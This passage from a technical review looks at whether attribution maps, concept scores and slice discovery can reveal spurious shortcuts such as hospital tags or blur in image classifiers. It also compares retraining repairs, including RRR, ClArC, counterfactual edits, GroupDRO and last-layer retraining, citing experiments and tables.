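The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For the three gradient-based methods used to produce the maps, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. Testers also rejected a model with a reset top layer and a model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they relied mostly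 on the wrong labels the model gave rather than on the maps.

The ratings for the model with the spurious signal were less decisive, at 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. People might pay more attention to maps when they can't judge the labels themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold in such tasks.

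### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Three of the same researchers and a new colleague later studied what happens when the person looking doesn't know which signal to look for (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of one class only, called the aligned class: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the tagged hand X-rays, the aligned class was "pre-puberty".

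A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so the researchers measured how much it relied on it. They took clean images that the model $f$ did not assign to the aligned class $j$, added the signal $c$, and counted how many switched to $j$. This share is the spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\big(\arg\max f(x\oplus c)=j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x\oplus c$ is the image with the signal added. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and signal. The score requires no explanation method.

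The researchers then compared attribution maps from faulty and normal models in three ways:

- The *known-signal* measure compares the faulty model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the two models' maps of a clean image. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's map then gives no hint of a problem.
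- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two models' maps of an image containing the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks as if it relied on the signal too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

They tested plain gradients and three refinements. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. The similarity index they used gives values well below 0.1 for random pairs of images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

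| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
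| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps showed reliance on a known tag reasonably well, but failed for the blur even though the researchers knew where to look.

A highlighted tag is also weak evidence that the model uses it. In the fourth row, the maps of a model that ignored the tag resembled the ideal map for a model that relied on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation has the highest known-signal score for the tag, but Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that resetting a network's upper layers to random values hardly changed the method's maps. The maps may therefore mostly show what is conspicuous in the image rather than what the model uses.

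Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that maps of clean images don't reveal an unknown signal, but the scores don't clearly support this. On their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity, so with three of the four methods the faulty model's maps did look different from the normal model's. Some of that difference could be ordinary variation between networks with different starting weights. Comparing two normal models would show how much, but the published tables don't include such a comparison. In any case, an engineer usually has no sound version of the suspect model to compare it with.

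The other kinds of explanation had similar limits. The researchers used TCAV to compute concept scores for six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge bone age. These scores did not differ detectably between the faulty and normal models, so an engineer who tested only those concepts would have had no warning. TCAV revealed the fault when the researchers also tested the tag as a concept, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. ACE, a related method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

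Rankings of influential training images could even be falsely reassuring. A common check is what share of the training images that most influenced an output belong to the same class as the test image. That share was higher in the faulty models than in the normal ones, so the faulty models looked healthier.

### Why a clean image hides the fault

A simplified model shows why a map of a clean image can't be relied on to reveal the tag. Suppose the score for "pre-puberty" is

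$$S(x)=h(x)+c\cdot\max\big(0,\;t(x)-\tau\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the evidence from the bones, $t(x)$ measures how much some part of the image looks like the tag, and $c$ is the weight the model gives to the tag. In a clean image $t(x)$ is below the threshold $\tau$, so the second term is zero and stays zero under any small change to the pixels. Its gradient is therefore zero too, and a gradient map looks the same whether $c$ is 0 or 100. The spurious score would be completely different in the two cases, because it adds the tag.

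To find the fault from a map, an engineer must have an image that contains the tag, ask for an explanation of the class the tag is aligned with, and recognise that the tag is irrelevant. If 1% of the available images have the tag, a random sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including one. SpRAy improves those odds by grouping the maps of a whole collection.

Real networks don't separate neatly into two terms. A network that can rely on a tag may learn less about bones, which would change $h(x)$ and therefore the map of a clean image. This would fit the weak similarities in the table. But an engineer who noticed that a map gave unusual weight to the wrist couldn't infer from it that a tag was the cause.

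### What two hundred people decided

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the faults. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same five-point scale as in 2020. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

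| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the faulty model. All three types of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating is unlikely to stop a deployment. Participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their doubts weren't specific to the fault.

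Among participants who knew about possible signals, only those with concept scores rejected the faulty model. This is likely because TCAV scores each named concept separately, so someone who has heard of the signal can look up its score. With a heatmap, they still have to decide whether a bright patch matters. The warning alone did not help, since informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the normal one.

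The study may underestimate what specialists can do. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Most practitioners in the bird-classifier study by Balayn and colleagues found bugs, although they had an hour and a richer tool.

### Information that a person may not be able to use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown signal even if people don't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is faulty. For each planted signal, the test works as follows:

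1. The researchers train 100 faulty networks and 100 normal ones from different starting weights.
2. They compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind and train the reader to tell the two kinds apart.
3. They test the reader on new images and on the 30 networks of each kind that it hasn't seen.

The score is the reader's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance. The idea comes from information theory. When both kinds of network are equally common, the lowest average loss that any reader can achieve, measured in bits, is

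$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_{\text{faulty}},\,P_{\text{normal}}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, in which case the reader can only guess, and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real readers fall short of this optimum, which makes their loss a poor estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

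They used two collections of simple computer-made pictures, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects). The planted signals were a small square, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The hardest test used clean images from classes that had nothing to do with the signal:

| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.590, 0.689, 0.610 | 1.00, 0.997, 0.984 |
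| Influential training images | 0.860, 0.829, 0.707 | 0.615, 0.844, 0.645 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.578, 0.596, 0.652 | 0.562, 0.636, 0.566 |

All of these are better than chance, and on 3dshapes the reader recognised faulty models from their heatmaps almost every time. The explanations therefore contain information about the fault, even on images that don't show it.

A heatmap probably isn't supposed to convey that information. Cardozo and colleagues also simulated ideal heatmaps that mark exactly what each model relies on. With these, the reader's accuracy on clean images from unrelated classes was 0.492, no better than guessing. The real heatmaps must have differed in some other way, perhaps through side effects of training like the change in $h(x)$ described above.

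This doesn't show that a person could use the information. Cardozo and colleagues write that a human would see no obvious sign of the fault in the heatmaps, although they didn't test any people. They also trained their reader on 140 networks, half of which had the exact planted signal it would later have to detect. An engineer with one suspect model and no idea what the fault is can't build such a reader. A fairer test of unknown signals would train the reader on squares and stripes and then test it on noise.

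Cardozo and colleagues also compared the explanations only with one another. A reader given the networks' plain output scores might have done equally well, as in the driving audit by Advani and colleagues.

Even when people can see the information, they may not act on it, as the testers in the 2020 study showed.

### Searching the errors instead

Slice discovery looks for unsuspected faults by starting from the model's errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group $S$ of images that is as coherent as possible and on which the model's expected loss $\ell$ exceeds the overall average by some margin $\epsilon$:

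$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid x\in S\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big]+\epsilon$$

The search needs labelled images that the model hasn't trained on, because a deep network makes too few informative errors on its training images. A typical algorithm summarises each image as an embedding, then groups images that are similar both in content and in whether the model got them wrong. A person then describes what the images in each group have in common.

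This approach can find a shortcut only where the shortcut causes errors. It could expose the drain-reliant pneumothorax classifier if the test set had enough untreated patients. If every test patient had a drain, the shortcut would cause few errors, leaving no slice to find.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of slices are correct. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five kinds of object. As a baseline, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and, for each group, described where the model fails.

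To check a description, the researchers collected new photographs that matched it, using CLIP to find candidates and confirming the matches by hand. They counted the description as correct if accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on photographs of the object in general. They found at least 15 matching photographs, the minimum needed to judge a description, for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

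| Source of the group | Descriptions that were correct | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The algorithms can therefore help, but about half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. A team that acted on a wrong description could spend months collecting photographs to fix a problem that didn't exist.

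Descriptions that fitted their slices well were no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on the two algorithms.

This happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of trains in all weather, including snow. In 200 snowy photographs of trains, it misses about 60. An algorithm could put 20 of those misses into one slice, and a viewer would correctly notice that every photograph in it shows snow. The viewer might then conclude that snow causes the errors, because the slice leaves out the 140 or so snowy photographs in which the model detected the train.

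People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and they gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For example, all three wrote that the model misses broccoli on pizza for one slice. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more often than these students did when looking at everyday objects. Some disagreement could be useful if a team treats each description as a hypothesis to check.

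Several later tools make the checking easier. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes software that searches for every example matching a criterion stated in words, whether the model got it right or wrong. *GH-ESD* (2025) scores each detected object by how strongly it fits a hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis only if errors rise consistently with that score. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users explore slices interactively and search with natural-language queries. In the train example, the first two approaches would bring the 140 successes back into the comparison.

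### What newer methods have been tested on

Searches found no 2025 or 2026 replication of the 200-person study with vision transformers or newer explanations such as sparse features. Recent work on transformers has mostly looked for faults that researchers already knew about. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the spurious features in seven ImageNet classes, but earlier work had already reported shortcuts in all seven. The two shortcuts that Chen and colleagues found with concept circuits were also known. These results show that the methods can recover real shortcuts, a necessary first step, but someone who knows what to look for may recognise a feature that someone unfamiliar with the problem would miss.

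The closest recent planted-fault test uses an AI agent instead of a human investigator. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 models with known faults. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that lowers the score when some attribute is missing. One bird detector gives lower scores to birds that aren't on a beach.

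The agent, built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, looks at the images that get the highest scores, proposes an explanation, and generates or edits images to test it. Once it has a conclusion, it checks the vision model's scores on new images with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts another round, up to ten.

For the models with strong reliance, a second language model rated the agent's descriptions closer to the truth than those of three rival methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted attributes. Five of them required both attributes, and the agent identified both in four of these models. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent identified both in only one model, probably because it stopped after finding one attribute.

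The agent experiments on the model's inputs and outputs and doesn't use attribution maps, concept scores or sparse features, so its results are evidence for testing behaviour rather than for explaining internals. Starting from the highest-scoring images also gives it a way around the clean-image problem, because a model that relies on tags would tend to score tagged images highly. However, the planted faults were fairly easy to name, since the second network usually recognised the attribute from a description in words. A faint blur or a scanner's noise pattern would be harder to propose as a hypothesis, and an image generator might not reproduce it well enough for a test.

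When Li and colleagues ran the agent on existing models, it reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody planted this dependence, so there is no known answer to compare the report with, and the agent tested it on generated pictures. A team that wanted to use the detector in a car could test the claim on real photographs by editing out the crosswalks and counting how many pedestrians the detector then misses.

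## Can a fault be repaired by retraining on corrected explanations or data?

Suppose tests confirm that a bone-age network relies on a hospital tag. An engineer can then penalise the network for using the tag's pixels, add training images in which the tag is misleading, or rebalance the existing images so that the tag no longer predicts the label. The penalty requires knowing the tag's position in each image, adding images requires an editing tool, and rebalancing requires only a record of which images have a tag.

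### Penalising forbidden pixels

The penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For each training image $n$ they define a mask $A_n$ that is 1 at every forbidden pixel $d$ and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

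Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The "right answers" term is the usual loss. The "right reasons" term adds up the squared gradients at the forbidden pixels, so it is large when small changes to those pixels would change the output. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ so that the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms counted about equally. They shrank gradients in forbidden areas rather than enlarging them in permitted ones because nobody knows in advance how large a legitimate gradient should be.

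In the simplified bone-age model from the previous section, for example, the score was $S(x)=h(x)+c\cdot\max(0,\,t(x)-\tau)$, where $c$ is the weight of the tag. On an image with a tag, the gradient at the tag's pixels is $c\,\nabla t(x)$, so the penalty grows with $c^2$ and training pushes $c$ towards zero. On an image without a tag, that gradient is already zero, so only masks on tagged images help.

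Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the square's shade revealed the digit, and in testing it was random. Ordinary training reached 55% test accuracy, compared with 96% on digits without squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem, though a grey square in a corner is very easy to mask.

Making the masks takes work. In another experiment, on images of 5 by 5 pixels, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, to make a network switch from one rule to another, though 50 were enough when every training batch included masked images. For the X-rays, someone first has to know about the tag and find images that contain it. At half a minute per outline, 1,000 masks would then take about eight hours. That is practical for a tag, which anyone can recognise, but a mask of diseased tissue needs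 a radiologist.

A mask for a blur has to cover the whole blurred area. If that is the entire X-ray, the penalty discourages the network from using the bones as much as from using the blur. The same applies to a scanner's noise pattern, or to the hospital signal in the pneumonia study, which was present in most regions of the image.

### The Reveal to Revise loop

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, automate much of the masking and add a test of the result. They call a visible spurious signal an artifact, and their procedure has five steps:

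1. Find a weakness. SpRAy, the method that groups attribution maps, can suggest one, or an engineer can look at the image regions that matter most to each of the network's internal features.
2. Label the affected images, which are those in the suspicious group or those that rank highest for the suspicious feature.
3. Localise the artifact. A linear classifier learns to tell the activations of affected images from those of other images. Software then traces this classifier's output back to the pixels and turns the resulting heatmap into a mask.
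4. Correct the network with the mask or with the direction that the linear classifier learned.
5. Re-evaluate it on test images with the artifact added.

If the engineer finds another weakness, the loop starts again.

In a collection of children's hand X-rays, every hand has been scaled to about the same size, so the lead letter "L" that marks the left side looks larger next to a small child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age partly from the size of the letter. This fault would be hard to guess, and SpRAy formed no group for it, but inspecting internal features revealed it.

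Pahde and colleagues compared four corrections on networks that classify skin lesions. They pasted a piece of text into 10% of the melanoma training images, and later into every test image. RRR is their version of the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty. It uses the cosine similarity between the gradient and the mask, so shrinking all the gradients doesn't lower the penalty. CDEP also penalises importance inside the mask but computes it without gradients. a-ClArC adds the artifact's direction to the activations of all images during retraining, so that the direction no longer helps distinguish the classes. p-ClArC suppresses the direction when the network is in use and needs no retraining. Each cell in the table gives the share of the attribution map's relevance that falls on the text, followed by the accuracy with the text on every image.

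| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3%, 19.1% | 37.6%, 35.6% | 63.9%, 30.2% |
| RRR | 12.0%, 32.4% | 16.9%, 75.7% | 24.6%, 65.9% |
| CDEP | 78.4%, 18.9% | 22.2%, 59.4% | not run |
| p-ClArC | 76.1%, 19.1% | 33.6%, 34.4% | 62.5%, 29.8% |
| a-ClArC | 75.5%, 21.0% | 38.4%, 45.3% | 65.6%, 79.4% |

RRR was the most consistent correction, but it lowered the ResNet's accuracy on the original test images from 89.5% to 84.8%. No correction worked well on VGG-16, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to retraining only the last layer.

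For plasters, which occur naturally in the skin collection, the improvements were much smaller. RRR cut the relevance on plasters in VGG-16 from 45.5% to 14.3%, but accuracy on images with an added plaster rose only from 71.5% to 74.4%. An added plaster can hide part of the lesion, so some of the remaining errors may not come from a shortcut.

They also ran the loop three times on VGG-16, for skin markers, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping each earlier penalty in place so that the network wouldn't relearn an old shortcut. Accuracy improved slightly for all three artifacts and barely fell on the original images. But the same localisation step produced both the training masks and the plasters and rulers used for testing. If it misses part of an artifact, such as the shadow beside a ruler, that part will be missing from the test too.

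### Why a cleaner map is weak evidence of repair

In two cases in the comparison of corrections, the attribution map did not match the network's behaviour. After RRR, VGG-16 had the lowest relevance on the text of any network in the table, yet it still misclassified two thirds of the images with added text. After a-ClArC, EfficientNet had slightly more relevance on the text than before, but the highest accuracy in the table.

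A network can satisfy the penalty without giving up the shortcut, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose the tag's effect in the bone-age model levels off once the tag is clearly visible:

$$S(x)=h(x)+c\cdot\min\big(1,\;\max(0,\;t(x)-\tau)\big)$$

For a clear tag, $t(x)-\tau$ is above 1 and the last term is $c$. Small changes to the tag's pixels then have no effect, so the gradient map is blank there and the penalty is zero, but removing the tag would still lower the score by $c$. A network could also learn to identify the hospital from pixels outside the mask. Once training has optimised the map, a clean map is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked.

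Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the link between saliency maps and performance on chest X-rays. In one experiment, networks learned to detect an enlarged heart from images in which 90% of the ill patients came from one of two hospital collections. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images were taken from the same side of the body, either front or back. The researchers reversed both relations in the test images, so a network that relied on them would do badly. They marked the relevant region of each image with a circle that excluded the edges or with a radiologist's box around the pneumonia. They then scored the overlap between that region and the strongest pixels in the gradient map, with 1 as a perfect match.

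| Training | Hospital shortcut: AUROC, overlap | View shortcut: AUROC, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.11 |
| GradMask (penalises the gradient of the difference between class scores) | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.17 |
| ActDiff (penalises changes in activations when pixels outside the region are shuffled) | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| Training on images with those pixels shuffled | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.07 |

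GradMask produced the best maps for the view shortcut, but its network was no better than guessing. ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps overlapped slightly less with the pneumonia than before. RRR failed in both experiments, even though it worked on the digits.

Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and unusually strong shifts. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09 for the hospital shortcut. For that shortcut, two of the methods improved both the maps and the AUROC, so maps aren't always misleading. Retraining can also harm a network that has no fault. When neither hospital had more ill patients than the other, ActDiff cut AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63.

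### Retraining on counterfactual images

Showing the network images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer avoids masks altogether. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a paper from October 2026, generate such images with the help of a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP. Their method, DiDAE, works as follows:

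1. The foundation model turns an image into a vector $z$. A dictionary, which can be a sparse autoencoder, describes $z$ as a combination of directions $v_k$ with coefficients $c_k$.
2. The software moves one coefficient to the highest or lowest value $c'_k$ found in a set of validation images, which gives $z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$.
3. An image generator draws the picture that corresponds to $z'$, while a stored code preserves details such as pose and layout.
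4. If the edit changes the classifier's output, a teacher (a person or another program) decides whether the change was justified. In a hair-colour task, for example, an edit that turns blond hair brown should change the output, so the teacher discards that picture. An edit that changes only the person's apparent sex should not, so that picture joins the training set with its original label.
5. The classifier trains further on the enlarged set.

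DiDAE does not need to compute gradients for each image. On simple synthetic images, it made about 48 counterfactuals per second, while gradient-based methods took 30 seconds or more per counterfactual.

Bender and colleagues measure repair by the share of the remaining error that it removes. If $A$ is accuracy averaged over every combination of class and shortcut, then

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}}$$

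The Gain was 77% on the synthetic pictures, 36% on hair colour, and 35% on tumour detection in tissue images, where the hospital was the shortcut. The tumour result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but it is still notable because the training set contained no images in which the hospital was misleading, so rebalancing the data was not possible. An older and much slower counterfactual method reached a Gain of 91% on the synthetic pictures.

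In most of these tests the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut, and an engineer who had such a classifier could deploy it instead. The researchers also tried a more realistic teacher, a person who labels each direction once after looking at a page of before-and-after pairs. The person did as well as the classifier on the synthetic pictures, but on hair colour the Gain fell from 33% to 21%.

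A teacher's mistakes can cancel the benefit of retraining. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this on a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water scenes that usually match the type of bird, with an added watermark that partly predicts the label. Retraining on pictures with swapped backgrounds raised accuracy in the worst group, where background and watermark both mislead, from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong type of bird but kept the old label, accuracy in that group was only 63.4%. A teacher would introduce this kind of error by failing to notice that an edit changed the lesion as well as the plaster.

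Bender and colleagues also used DiDAE to search for shortcuts. They ranked the features of a public sparse autoencoder by how often editing each one changed the output of a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Graffiti, a known shortcut for freight cars, ranked high, and so did railway tracks, which they say nobody had reported as a shortcut before. Both kinds of car run on tracks, so tracks shouldn't affect the classification. Recent methods have rarely found shortcuts that weren't already on a list. However, the paper's first author judged which features were spurious, and many of the edits changed the whole scene instead of just the tracks.

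The repair of that fault is less convincing. Average accuracy across the four groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which the paper reports as a Gain of 21.6%. But one group had only 28 test pictures, and correcting a single error among them would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the entire 0.8-point improvement.

### Repairs that need only group labels

None of this shows that the repair itself needs an explanation. If an engineer knows which images have a tag, every image belongs to a group defined by its label and by whether it has the tag. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) trains the network to do well on its worst group:

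$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\big]$$

Last-layer retraining requires even less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observe that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the proper features too. They trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but the same network reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background improved from 38.4% to 94%.

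The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all the earlier layers and refits the last one with logistic regression, using a small dataset in which every group is equally common. For networks trained on ImageNet, this takes minutes on one graphics processor.

DFR can't recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit in artificial images where a very simple shortcut always agreed with a much harder real feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

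Comparisons between these approaches are scarce. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers often develop repair methods in isolation and rarely test them against similar ones. Alavi's recent comparison used the same type of pretrained network and the same training settings for all methods. The entries are accuracy in the worst group:

| Method | What it requires | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA (hair colour) |
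|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Labels | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| GroupDRO | Group labels | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | Small set with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | The operations that built the benchmark | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| Generated edits | An image editor and automatic checks | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits performed best, but they rely on the same operations that created the benchmark, such as swapping one background for another. Nobody has such a tool for real X-rays. Generated edits are closer to what an engineer could use, but DFR outperformed them on all three benchmarks. Alavi attributes this to the image editor, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. The suggested edits came from captions of images the network misclassified, not from attribution maps or internal features.

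Bender and colleagues found the opposite order. On their synthetic pictures, counterfactual retraining had a Gain of 80%, compared with 21% for GroupDRO and 2% for DFR. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards, the Gains were 16%, 5% and 0%, although the baseline figures came from an earlier paper.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how many counterexamples the data contain. In the synthetic pictures, the shortcut was misleading in only 2% of the training set. Alavi also trained networks from scratch on 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. All four mislead at once in one picture in 160,000, so a training set of this size usually contains no such picture. GroupDRO reached 34.4% accuracy in the worst group and DFR reached 43.6%, compared with 71.3% for retraining on exact edits.

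Bender's team and Alavi each tested their own method against others, so neither comparison is independent. Alavi's paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI tools helped produce its theory, proofs and code, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

When a shortcut is known and the data contain enough counterexamples, explaining the model adds little to the repair. In the pneumonia study, spreading the cases evenly over the two hospitals improved results on the Indiana images without any masks or edits. Engineers may still learn from explanations which groups to label. Edited images are most useful when the data contain few or no counterexamples.

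### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and a repair may cover only one. According to Alavi, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, documented that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. One of its tests was UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car. When Alavi ran Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the images that a first network got wrong, it closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds, but the gap caused by misleading objects widened to 16.4 points.

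Alavi's explanation treats a network's decision as a vote. Suppose the lungs in an X-ray contribute 3 units of evidence for the right answer, while the tag contributes 2 units and the patient's position 4, each for or against it. A repair that makes the network ignore the tag has these effects:

| What misleads | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, right | 3 + 4 = 7, right |
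| Tag only | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5, right | 3 + 4 = 7, right |
| Position only | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, right | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |

The repair improves the worst case, but patients whose position is misleading now get a wrong answer, because the tag had been compensating for it. The weight on position did not change, so a drop in accuracy on one group doesn't prove that the network has come to rely more on the other shortcut.

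On the Waterbirds pictures with watermarks, training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group improved in both cases, and training the network to ignore both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. On the cat and dog pictures, which had eight planted shortcuts, training the network to ignore four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

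Pahde and colleagues saw no new shortcuts over three rounds, but they retrained only the last layer and warn that retraining more of the network could introduce some.

### Testing a repair by behaviour

A direct test, run before and after the repair, is to add the tag to clean images and count how many outputs switch. This is the spurious score from the planted-fault experiments, and it would expose the network whose response to the tag had levelled off. It also works for diffuse faults such as blur, which is easy to add to a test image but hard to mask. Removing the signal is a separate test, because a pneumothorax classifier might stop flagging every chest drain but still miss pneumothorax in patients without one.

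An edit can change an output for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so the test needs a placebo edit for comparison. Alavi first compared suspicious edits with harmless pixel changes, and the procedure wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one water scene for another. When Alavi compared against placebos like these instead, the procedure confirmed none. For a hospital tag, a suitable placebo might be a label of the same size with random letters.

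Checking which images the classifier gets better at also helps in evaluating a repair. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise fireboats from pictures chosen so that a jet of water indicated a fireboat. After the repair, accuracy on pictures without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on pictures with one barely changed (98.8% to 99.3%). This is the pattern to expect if the classifier had stopped depending on the jet. An equal rise in both groups could have come from the extra training alone.

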